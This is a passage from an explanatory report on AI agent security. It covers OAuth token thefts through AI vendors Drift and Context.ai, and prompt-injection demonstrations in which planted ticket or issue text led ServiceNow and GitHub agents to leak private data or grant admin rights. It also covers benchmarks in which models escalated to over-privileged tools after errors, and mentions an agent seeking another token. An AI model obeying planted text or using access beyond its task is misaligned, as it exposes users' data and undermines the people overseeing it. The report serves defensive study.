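Some programmers then published these files with their code. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in places that included older versions of the code and saved agent transcripts. Any stranger can find those credentials, and an agent that can read the files may find them too.

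Railway's dashboard already kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but the API endpoint the agent called did not. Railway has since applied the same delay to all API deletions and to backups, rather than adding another confirmation prompt. The delay protects customers even if an agent has a valid token and acts unsupervised, as long as someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. It is a modest inconvenience, mostly for customers who want their data deleted immediately.

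An action can be undone only if the service is able to reverse it. The assistant that exposed live passwords had only read some settings, which would not normally trigger a warning about destructive actions. Reading a password can't be undone, so its owner has to replace it.

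## Access granted to AI vendors: Salesloft Drift and Vercel

The PocketOS agent found the token on one of the company's own computers. But when a company connects an outside AI product to its email or customer records, the vendor holds the token, usually alongside its other customers' tokens. Anyone who breaks into the vendor may be able to use them all.

In August 2025, thieves used access granted to Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, to take data from its customers. In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel disclosed that an intruder had got in through an AI tool called Context.ai. People carried out both attacks using access the AI products supplied, and the products themselves took no part in the thefts. However, an agent holding the same access tokens could have reached the same data.

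### How the connection works

Most of these connections use OAuth, the standard that agents also rely on for access to their tools. Suppose an employee wants an outside vendor's assistant to work on files in the company's Google account. The vendor has already registered the assistant with Google and received an ID and a secret that identify it. For a web application, Google describes roughly this sequence:

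1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to Google with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading files or sending mail.
2. Google asks the employee to log in and to consent to those scopes.
3. If the employee agrees, Google issues a code, which the vendor's server exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
4. The server presents the access token with each request until the token expires.
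5. The server stores the refresh token and uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires. The employee does not need to be there.

The vendor never sees the employee's password, but a thief may not need it, because the refresh token can be used to keep getting access. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the body that sets internet standards, calls refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent everything the user granted to the application. It says a service may cancel these tokens when the user changes their password, but does not require it.

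How long a refresh token lasts depends on the service. Salesforce, whose software many companies use for customer records, said in an older guide that its refresh tokens stay valid by default until the user or an administrator revokes them. A vendor can also cancel its customers' tokens all at once by changing the keys that identify its application, as Drift's owner eventually did.

A company's security staff may not know that the token exists. By default, Google lets employees with business accounts sign in to any outside application, and the application can then request access to any of that employee's Google data. Salesforce also lets all users authorise applications themselves by default, according to Varonis' *OAuth Connected Application Control*.

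The customer's security therefore depends partly on the vendor's. Google or Salesforce will normally accept a valid token whether the vendor or a thief presents it, and the customer cannot inspect or repair the servers where the vendor stores the token.

### Drift: one vendor's tokens, hundreds of customers

Drift is a chatbot for company websites. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams and has since merged with Clari. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept contact details, sales records and often support correspondence with their own customers.

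The break-in started months before anyone lost Salesforce data. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services account and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, to investigate. Mandiant found that the intruder had used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied secrets from environment variables as well as code. One of those secrets may have given the intruder access to the Amazon account, but Salesloft has not confirmed this or explained how the intruder first got into GitHub.

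From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group. The group found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. It judged that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials, because the intruder searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

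Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Not all of them had data stolen. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts the login company Okta among the 700 or more targets, but Okta kept the intruder out. When CyberScoop wrote, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attacks involved them.

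Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

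### What one customer lost

Cloudflare, which runs network services for other companies' websites, published an unusually complete account from the customer's side (Cloudflare, 2025). The company used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential on 12 August, spent parts of several days studying how the records were organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

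Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft revoked the connection. It doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support requests, but people sometimes paste them in when something is broken. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of any of them.

The customers who had pasted in those tokens may never have used Drift. They had trusted Cloudflare, Cloudflare kept their messages in Salesforce, and Salesforce accepted Drift's token. If the intruder had used one of the 104 tokens before Cloudflare replaced it, the theft would have spread to companies with no connection to Salesloft. The intruder may have had this in mind, because on 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tested a token that Cloudflare had issued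 to one of its customers. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer's data.

### Vercel: one employee's grant

Unlike the Drift customers, who had deliberately connected a product they were using, Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, according to its statement *Security Update* (2026). In June 2025, Context.ai released the AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents made documents, presentations and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's own settings appear to have permitted.

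In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon Web Services account. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed a customer it knew was affected, and shut down the whole environment along with the consumer product. But the intruder had probably already copied some users' OAuth tokens, and shutting down the servers did not revoke them, so Google would still accept them. Context.ai says it learned about the copied tokens only in April, partly from Vercel.

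Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its customers store settings there as environment variables, which can include database passwords and keys for other services. The following steps combine Context.ai's statement with Vercel's bulletin (2026).

| What the intruder held | What accepted it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| An OAuth token, apparently from Context.ai | Vercel's Google Workspace, its company Google accounts | One employee's Google account |
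| Control of that Google account | Vercel's own service | The employee's Vercel account |
| Control of the Vercel account | Vercel's internal systems | A Vercel environment |
| Access inside that environment | The systems holding customers' settings | Environment variables not marked "sensitive", in plain text |

Neither company has explained how the intruder took over the account in the first row. A token that lets an application work with a user's Google data does not normally let its holder take over that user's account.

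The last row depended on which variables Vercel's customers had marked "sensitive". Vercel stores those in a form that nobody can read back, and it had no evidence that the intruder obtained any of them. Unmarked variables could be decrypted. Vercel warned that deleting a project would not be enough, because a stolen password might still give access to a customer's production systems elsewhere.

Vercel has not said how many customers lost data. It first said that a limited subset of customers was affected, and later found a small number of additional accounts. Its wider search also found some compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to this incident. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to confirm that the intruder had not altered the software packages Vercel publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October.

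### Where the accounts of the Vercel breach differ

How the intruder got into Context.ai is less certain than some reports imply. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Hudson Rock had found that password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. Hudson Rock said the intrusion may have started there. Trend Micro presents this as fact, but neither Vercel's bulletin nor Context.ai's statement mentions the infection.

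Another security company, OX Security, traces the breach to a Context.ai browser extension that the Vercel employee installed, while Context.ai says the employee signed up for the AI Office Suite. Both accounts could be right. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found that the extension asked for separate permission to read the user's Google Drive files, and that Google had removed the extension from its store on 27 March. A seller using the name of ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered the stolen data for $2 million, but a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor.

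The two companies also emphasize different mistakes. Vercel's bulletin traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai and does not mention the "Allow All" grant or Vercel's own settings, both of which Context.ai mentions. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but its account is plausible because Google allows this kind of grant by default.

Context.ai was responsible for losing the token and for not recognising the loss for about a month. Vercel was responsible for much of what followed, because an intruder who controlled one employee's account could get from there to customers' passwords. A phishing email or a stolen laptop might have started the same chain without involving an AI company. Blasco told The Hacker News that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique." He thought agent products made the old problem worse because they collect broad access to many services,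 and the companies holding that access are often young and lack mature security.

### Approval by an administrator

Administrator approval is the usual remedy most likely to have stopped the Vercel breach. Google lets an administrator block all unreviewed outside applications, or limit them to a user's name, email address and profile picture. Either setting would have blocked the employee's grant. The administrator can also let employees request applications, so the employee might still have got the tool, but a reviewer could first have asked why it needed so much access.

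Approval would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the customers had chosen the product and their administrators managed the connection. Even a careful review reveals little about how a vendor stores tokens. Zscaler, a security company, lost customer data through Drift. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire "and probably hundreds, if not thousands of others".

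### Narrower scopes

Narrower scopes would have reduced the losses from Drift but not prevented them. A sales agent needs some contact records to do its job, and a thief with its token could have taken those. Its need to read old support cases is less clear. Letting a website visitor contact Cloudflare might require permission to create a case, but hardly permission to read everyone else's. Without that read permission, the thief could not have used the agent's token to get the 104 Cloudflare tokens in those cases.

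The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

A narrower grant would probably have helped at Vercel. Google lets an administrator approve an application for specified data only, so Vercel could have limited the assistant to, for example, files the employee picked. Whether this would have stopped the breach depends on which permission let the intruder take over the account, which nobody has explained.

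Vercel could also have limited what an intruder could read once inside. After the breach, it made new environment variables "sensitive" by default. If it had done so earlier, the intruder would have found far fewer readable passwords, regardless of how the break-in started.

### Tokens that expire

Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference in either case if the thief also held a refresh token, so the refresh token has to expire too. Salesforce now recommends a limit of 90 days or fewer in *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, its advice on one of its own tools. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* also describes a control that cancels refresh tokens after 30 days without use.

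That limit would not have helped most Drift customers, who were still using their connections. Zscaler, however, had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, and had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The token might have been idle for about one to seven weeks by the time of the thefts, so it is unclear whether a 30-day limit would have disabled the token in time. Secureworks, a company in the Sophos group, had removed Drift and all its integrations in April, so it had no such token left.

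Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its third-party connections every week. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account about four and a half days before copying the support cases, so a weekly change would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of happening in that interval. The change would have helped only if the intruder could no longer fetch the new secret from Drift.

It is impossible to judge whether expiry would have helped Vercel, because neither company has said when the employee granted access, last used the product or lost the token.

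### An inventory of grants

Google gives administrators a list of the outside applications that have accessed company data, with the number of people using each one and the scopes it requested, but the list only helps if someone acts on it. Vercel's staff could have found the Context.ai grant there and revoked it. But they would have needed a reason to object to it, and Context.ai had not warned them in March. A regular review that removed any unapproved application with broad scopes might have caught the grant without a warning.

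In the Drift case, an inventory would have been more useful after the first thefts, when Google widened its warning from Salesforce to everything connected to Drift and customers had to work out what that included. It would not have prevented those thefts. Zscaler already knew about its leftover token and had scheduled it for removal.

### Tying a token to its holder

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from Okta. The intruder also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, and failed. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the company had set Salesforce to accept such tokens only from approved network addresses, and the intruder's was not among them. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but this control is a Salesforce feature that other Drift customers could have used.

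Drift's customers could also have known which IP addresses to allow. Drift's traffic came from a fixed set of addresses, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says the list was available before the attack. The same was true of Gainsight, another business software vendor, from which attackers stole Salesforce tokens in autumn 2025. That theft put more than 200 organisations at risk. Okta was a customer of both vendors and lost nothing in either attack.

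Network limits would therefore have stopped most of the Drift thefts, at least as the intruder carried them out. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that the attempts came in a short burst and were not persistent. Many companies don't set such limits because doing so is slow, manual work, and Okta complains that many services don't offer them. The limits would have helped Vercel only if it had known about Context.ai and restricted which addresses could use Context.ai's token, but if it had known about Context.ai, it could have revoked the grant instead.

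A token can also be tied to a cryptographic key. The application must then prove with each request that it holds the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this for access tokens. It could have stopped both attacks without any action by the customer, if the vendor and the service had both supported it and the vendor had kept the private key where an intruder who took the tokens could not also use the key.

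Tying a token to an address or a key would not restrain an agent that the vendor itself runs. If someone misled the agent, or it chose a harmful way to finish a task, its requests would still come from the approved address and carry the right key. Salesforce or Google would accept them like the vendor's ordinary traffic, and only the token's scope would limit what the agent could do. Standards for exchanging a broad token for a narrower one are meant to address this problem.

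## Agents that act with someone else's authority: ServiceNow and GitHub

The intruders at Drift and Context.ai had to steal tokens, but someone who can put text in front of an agent may not need to, because the agent already has a token and may follow instructions in the text. Security companies have shown this with help-desk software from ServiceNow and with code stored on GitHub. The first demonstrations were further examples of Hardy's confused deputy. A person with few rights wrote instructions, a person with many rights asked an agent for help, and the agent followed the first person's instructions using the second person's rights.

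### Two agents and one ticket

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Employees report problems by filing tickets, and access rules determine who can read each ticket. ServiceNow's agents can sort tickets, change records and send email. The agents were part of Now Assist, which ServiceNow combined with other products in May under the name Otto (ServiceNow, 2026).

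A ServiceNow agent that can't finish a task alone can get help from another through what the company calls agent discovery. According to AppOmni, a company that secures business software, a component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent, so nobody has to connect the two in advance. It searches only among discoverable agents in the same team.

Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what this made possible and published the results in November 2025. Costello set up a channel that only an administrator could use and put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in it. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to file a ticket containing a prompt injection.

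When the administrator had the first agent handle the ticket, the agent followed the planted text and called on the second agent. Together, the agents read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the low-ranking user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email record contents to an outsider and to make a user an administrator. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the work as risk research, not as an incident.

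AppOmni describes the first agent as recruiting more powerful ones, which is accurate if power means tools. The second agent did not need greater rights, because these agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the interaction. The first agent therefore already had the administrator's authority and lacked only a tool for changing records. A reviewer who examined the ticket-sorting agent alone would have found it close to harmless, but what an agent in such a team can do depends on who invoked it and on the tools of every other agent it can enlist.

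### The default settings

Three defaults connected the two agents. Both language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported discovery. ServiceNow automatically put agents deployed to the same channel in the same team, and it made each agent discoverable on publication. AppOmni says customers often don't realise that their agents are in the same team.

The attack also required tools that could act without a person's approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and limiting each team of agents to those needed for one task. Smaller teams limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't prevent the injection. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but customers can follow this advice using ServiceNow's own settings.

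ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello did not really dispute this, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow is right that its access rules worked as designed and that customers could change the settings. But an intended default can still be a bad one, and customers who accepted these settings had connected every agent in a channel without deciding to.

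### One token for public and private code

ServiceNow's agents found each other inside one product. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, a user can give an agent similar access across many products. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a set of tools. If the server uses the user's credential to carry out the agent's calls, connecting it gives the agent access to whatever that credential allows. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a growing share that take actions.

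GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read and change code repositories. The server can reach private repositories because it works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. People who run it on their own computers give it a personal access token, and GitHub advises them to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting" to their AI tools.

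*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated the danger using an account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the attacker planted instructions in one. The owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the owner's salary, plan to move to South America and details of private projects.

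Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow them.

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Reading issues, reading files and proposing changes are ordinary functions. The leak was possible because one agent could do all of them in both public and private repositories. Connecting an agent to more servers creates more such combinations. For example, text in an email might lead the agent to change something on GitHub.

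A token that worked only for the public repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs recommends limiting access this way, but it says fixed permissions often make an agent less useful. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. That would also have stopped this attack, but it would prevent an agent from updating a shared library and a program in another repository that depends on it during the same session.

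### GitHub's changes and a second leak

GitHub has since added several protections. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted version of the server would scan tool calls on public repositories and block any containing an exposed secret, such as a token. It acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data, so a salary, for example, would still get through.

In December, GitHub (2025) began removing text that human readers can't see and introduced an optional lockdown mode. With lockdown on, an agent working in a public repository receives issues and comments only from people who have permission to change its code. This would have kept the attacker's issue from reaching the agent, but it would also have blocked outsiders' genuine bug reports, which are a large part of what an owner wants help with. The mode also depends on GitHub correctly identifying who has that permission.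 The security company Aikido (2026) found a fault in that check, which version 1.0.3 fixed.

Since January, when an agent uses an older type of token, the server has also hidden tools that the token doesn't have permission to use, according to GitHub (2026). This reduces clutter and errors, but the token's permissions stay the same.

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed a similar leak in a newer GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue and posted a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An issue written by an outsider led it to post the contents of a private file in a public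 comment.

GitHub had anticipated such attacks. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the product's security, lists vetting everything an agent writes among its principles. But the safeguards failed after Noma tried different wordings, and the workflow was supposed to produce public comments. Noma suggested adding a note to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported the leak.

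The private repository was a security boundary, because GitHub would have refused the outsider's own request for the file. It failed only because the workflow could read inside the repository and publish outside it. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), goes too far in arguing that the repository "was never a security boundary" and was only an organisational one.

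Agentic Workflows can also filter what an agent reads by author. For public repositories, GitHub by default allows content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, along with changes they have already merged. It is unclear whether the workflow Noma tested used that default. A workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to use a looser filter anyway. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

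An experimental feature addresses the cause more directly. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes work with GitHub to label whatever GitHub's MCP server returns. Content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private ones is labeled private and trusted. A policy can then stop an agent that has read both untrusted and private material from posting in public. This would have blocked the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, but users have to switch it on, and GitHub's command-line agent enforces it for only some tools. The labeling also relies on attackers being outsiders. A low-ranking insider wrote AppOmni's planted ticket, and equivalent text in a private repository would be labeled trusted.

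### Why every permission check passed

AppOmni's and Invariant Labs' demonstrations went through the same steps, and the person or agent was entitled to take each one.

| Step | ServiceNow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants text | The user may file tickets | Anyone may open an issue on a public repository |
| Someone else asks an agent for help | The administrator may use the agent | The owner may use the agent |
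| The agent reads private material | The administrator may read the confidential ticket | The owner may read the private repositories |
| The agent copies it elsewhere | The administrator may change the user's ticket | The owner may open a pull request on the public repository |
| The attacker reads the copy | The user may read their own ticket | Anyone may read a public pull request |

A permission check tests whether the account behind a request may do one particular thing. Each check correctly allowed its request, but the outcome was wrong because the user had no right to learn what the confidential ticket contained. No single check tests for this kind of failure, which depends on how the steps combine.

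Surapani and colleagues suggest tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where information came from and where it can go. They argue that decisions about tool calls should consider both. ServiceNow and GitHub checked only the authority. Under that check, the administrator appears to have ordered the copy, although the instruction came from someone who could not have made the copy themselves.

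A person who has to approve each step could notice the problem, but may see only that an agent wants to update a ticket, which is a routine request. Microsoft's researchers propose showing where the untrusted text came from and who would gain access to the data. That would give the approver a much better chance of noticing the problem.

### Whose rights should count

An agent could act with its own rights, those of the user who made the request, or only the rights that both have. ServiceNow's current settings allow all three, according to its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026). An administrator can have an agent run as an "AI user" with fixed roles, or as a "dynamic user" with the roles of whoever invoked it. Role masking then limits a dynamic user to only the invoker's roles that are also on a list approved for the agent.

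Suppose a help-desk agent is allowed to read the company's list of laptops, place orders and update tickets. Employees can place orders but can't read the list. Administrators can do everything the agent can and also appoint other administrators.

| Request | Agent's own rights | Requesting user's rights | Only what both have |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for a new laptop, and the agent must look up the old one's warranty | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
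| An employee asks which laptops the directors have | Reveals them | Blocked | Blocked |
| An administrator asks the agent to sort tickets, and planted text leads it to try to make a ticket's author an administrator | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |

The third rule prevents both harmful outcomes, while each of the others allows one of them. But the third rule also prevents an employee from getting a laptop. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says AI users exist for this kind of need, where an agent requires permissions that the person invoking it doesn't have. A tool that can read the register but returns only the warranty date of the requester's own laptop would be safer. Someone would have to build it, make sure it couldn't return other entries, and do the same for every similar case.

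Even the third rule would not stop AppOmni's main attack. The planted text could lead the agent to copy a director's entry from the register into the author's ticket, and both the agent and the administrator would have the rights to do this. The rule leaves out the rights of the person who wrote the ticket. Adding them to the intersection would block the copy, but an agent that had read a stranger's bug report would then have only the stranger's rights, making it almost useless for fixing the bug. Designs that prevent such text from steering an agent's actions are meant to avoid this trade-off.

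The second and third rules also require a user. A workflow that starts automatically may have no user, or only the person whose click triggered it. ServiceNow's rules for combining rights have a similar gap. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026), when a workflow running as an AI user calls an agent that has role masking, the system compares the agent's approved list with the AI user's roles. The rights of the person who started the workflow no longer limit what the agent does.

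Chen says that role masking became a required part of setting up these agents in December 2025, a month after AppOmni published its research. Its effect still depends on how each customer configures it. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) warns that agents inherit all of the invoking user's roles wherever the feature is off, and according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, sufficiently senior administrators can override the requirement for a particular agent. A customer could also meet the requirement by approving nearly every role, which would restrict the agent very little.

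### Logs that name only the agent

After an attack like these, the records may not identify who caused it. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025), Now Assist tools ran as the logged-in user, but people using the product saw the transactions recorded in the agent's name. An investigator who started from such a record would find that an agent had changed a ticket, and might then identify the administrator who invoked it, but the administrator had not wanted the confidential text copied. In the GitHub attack, the agent used the owner's token, so the pull request would appear to be the owner's work.

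Because of this mistake, the company might discipline the administrator or switch off the agent, while the person who planted the text could file another ticket and wait for a different agent to read it.

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. For the two attacks, a useful log would have to record who made the request, which agents handled it, whose rights each agent used and who wrote the text the agents read.

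GitHub's filter for Agentic Workflows records the author of every item it removes, which helps to identify people whose attempts failed. Whoever wrote a successful attack would not be in that record, because the filter let their text through. A full list of what the agent read would include the attacker's text, but would not show which text made the agent act. If the agent had read 40 issues by 40 people, an investigator would still have to review them to find the likely cause.

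## Experiments on whether models keep to the access they need

The incidents show that agents sometimes use access their task does not require, but they do not show how often, because runs in which nothing goes wrong rarely attract attention. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving models more access than a task needs. They report rates from about 1% to over 90%, depending largely on the model, whether its tools fail and how clearly the request defines the job.

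### Six tools for the same job

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios, which they call ToolPrivBench. Each scenario has a request and six tools, any of which can do the whole job. Three are ordinary tools with limited access, and three are more powerful. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, which checks and logs the change. One powerful tool writes directly to the database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

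The agent is allowed to use all six tools, and the study measures whether it avoids the powerful ones without being required to. To keep the test fair, two language models and then human reviewers checked every scenario, and the researchers discarded those in which an ordinary tool could not do the job alone.

Yang and colleagues count an agent's choice of tool as over-privileged if a tool with a lower privilege level would also have been enough and the agent had not yet ruled it out. In their test, the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service down for maintenance, but a second call works. The powerful tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and its score is the share of scenarios in which it uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

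Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on more people or systems than the user had asked about. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, skipped checks in 45.7% of the scenarios where it could, but acted on extra people or systems in only 13.1% of the scenarios that allowed it. Yang and colleagues suggest that models favour actions that remove a constraint on completing the task.

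Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of its choices that were over-privileged rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This can happen because a request to change an employee's manager, for example, is harmless and gives the model nothing to refuse.

### When tools fail

Most of the over-privileged choices came after an error. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first, in 13 it did so after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it did so after two had failed.

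Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They also ran three small models with tools that always worked. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when the tools always worked, but its over-privileged rate was 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. They did not repeat this comparison with the five larger models, but none of those started with a powerful tool in more than 3.3% of scenarios.

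The same thing happened at PocketOS, where the agent looked for another token after a credential mismatch. A test in which every tool works will therefore miss much of the problem. But ToolPrivBench makes every ordinary tool fail once, so its rates are too high to use as estimates for everyday work, where tools seldom fail.

The exact rates also varied between the two studies. Parkinson and colleagues retested four of the models that had rates above 30%, and two fell well below that level. DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 31.8% to 18.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. The two teams ran the models on different systems and ordered the tools differently, which may explain some of the gap.

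Yang and colleagues also trained three small models to prefer ordinary tools, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. But in training, as in the test, ordinary tools failed on the first call and worked on the second. The models may have partly learned that retrying always works, which is often untrue outside the benchmark.

### Labels that show a tool's power

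Models might choose powerful tools because they do not realise how powerful they are. To find out, Parkinson and colleagues ran every model under five conditions:

- With nothing added, the model received only the task, a short general prompt and ordinary descriptions of the tools.
- With labels, each description also gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10.
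- With an instruction, the prompt told the model to follow least privilege and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level first.
- A fourth condition combined the labels with the instruction.
- A control used labels in the same format that gave a typical response time in seconds, which has nothing to do with privilege.

The control was needed because any added text in a tool's description can change which tool a model picks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the privilege labels without knowing which tools the benchmark treated as powerful. An independent person who rated 150 of the tools agreed with Claude's choice of class for 82% of them.

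The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 30.7% |
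| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices by between half and roughly two thirds on four of the five larger models, and by about a quarter on the two smaller Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made so few of these choices without labels that no effect was measurable. Showing response times did not significantly reduce the rate on any model and raised it on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-v3.2, so the labels worked because of the information they gave about privilege.

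Llama's improvement is misleading. With labels, the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, because after its first error it often called a tool that did not exist.

The labels in this experiment were also unusually good. In every scenario, their costs perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the two small Qwen models still showed most of the effect. Accidental errors in the labels may therefore do little harm, but a deliberately false label could steer a model towards a dangerous tool, so the labels would have to come from a source that the agent's other inputs cannot change.

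### Escalation delayed

ToolPrivBench's score does not count an agent's use of a powerful tool if all three ordinary tools have already failed once, even though any of the three would have worked on a second call. An agent can therefore improve its score by trying each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one.

Parkinson and colleagues found that labels alone mostly delayed escalation rather than preventing it. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B's early escalations fell from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%, but its late ones rose from 38.8% to 53.9%. The share it completed safely, without any powerful tool, hardly changed, from 18.8% to 21.5%. DeepSeek-v3.2 used powerful tools more often overall with labels than without them. Kimi K2.5 was the main exception. The share it completed safely rose from 5.5% to 14.2%.

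In one task, publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with nothing added tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it switched to the same powerful tool only after all three ordinary tools had returned errors. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and that worked.

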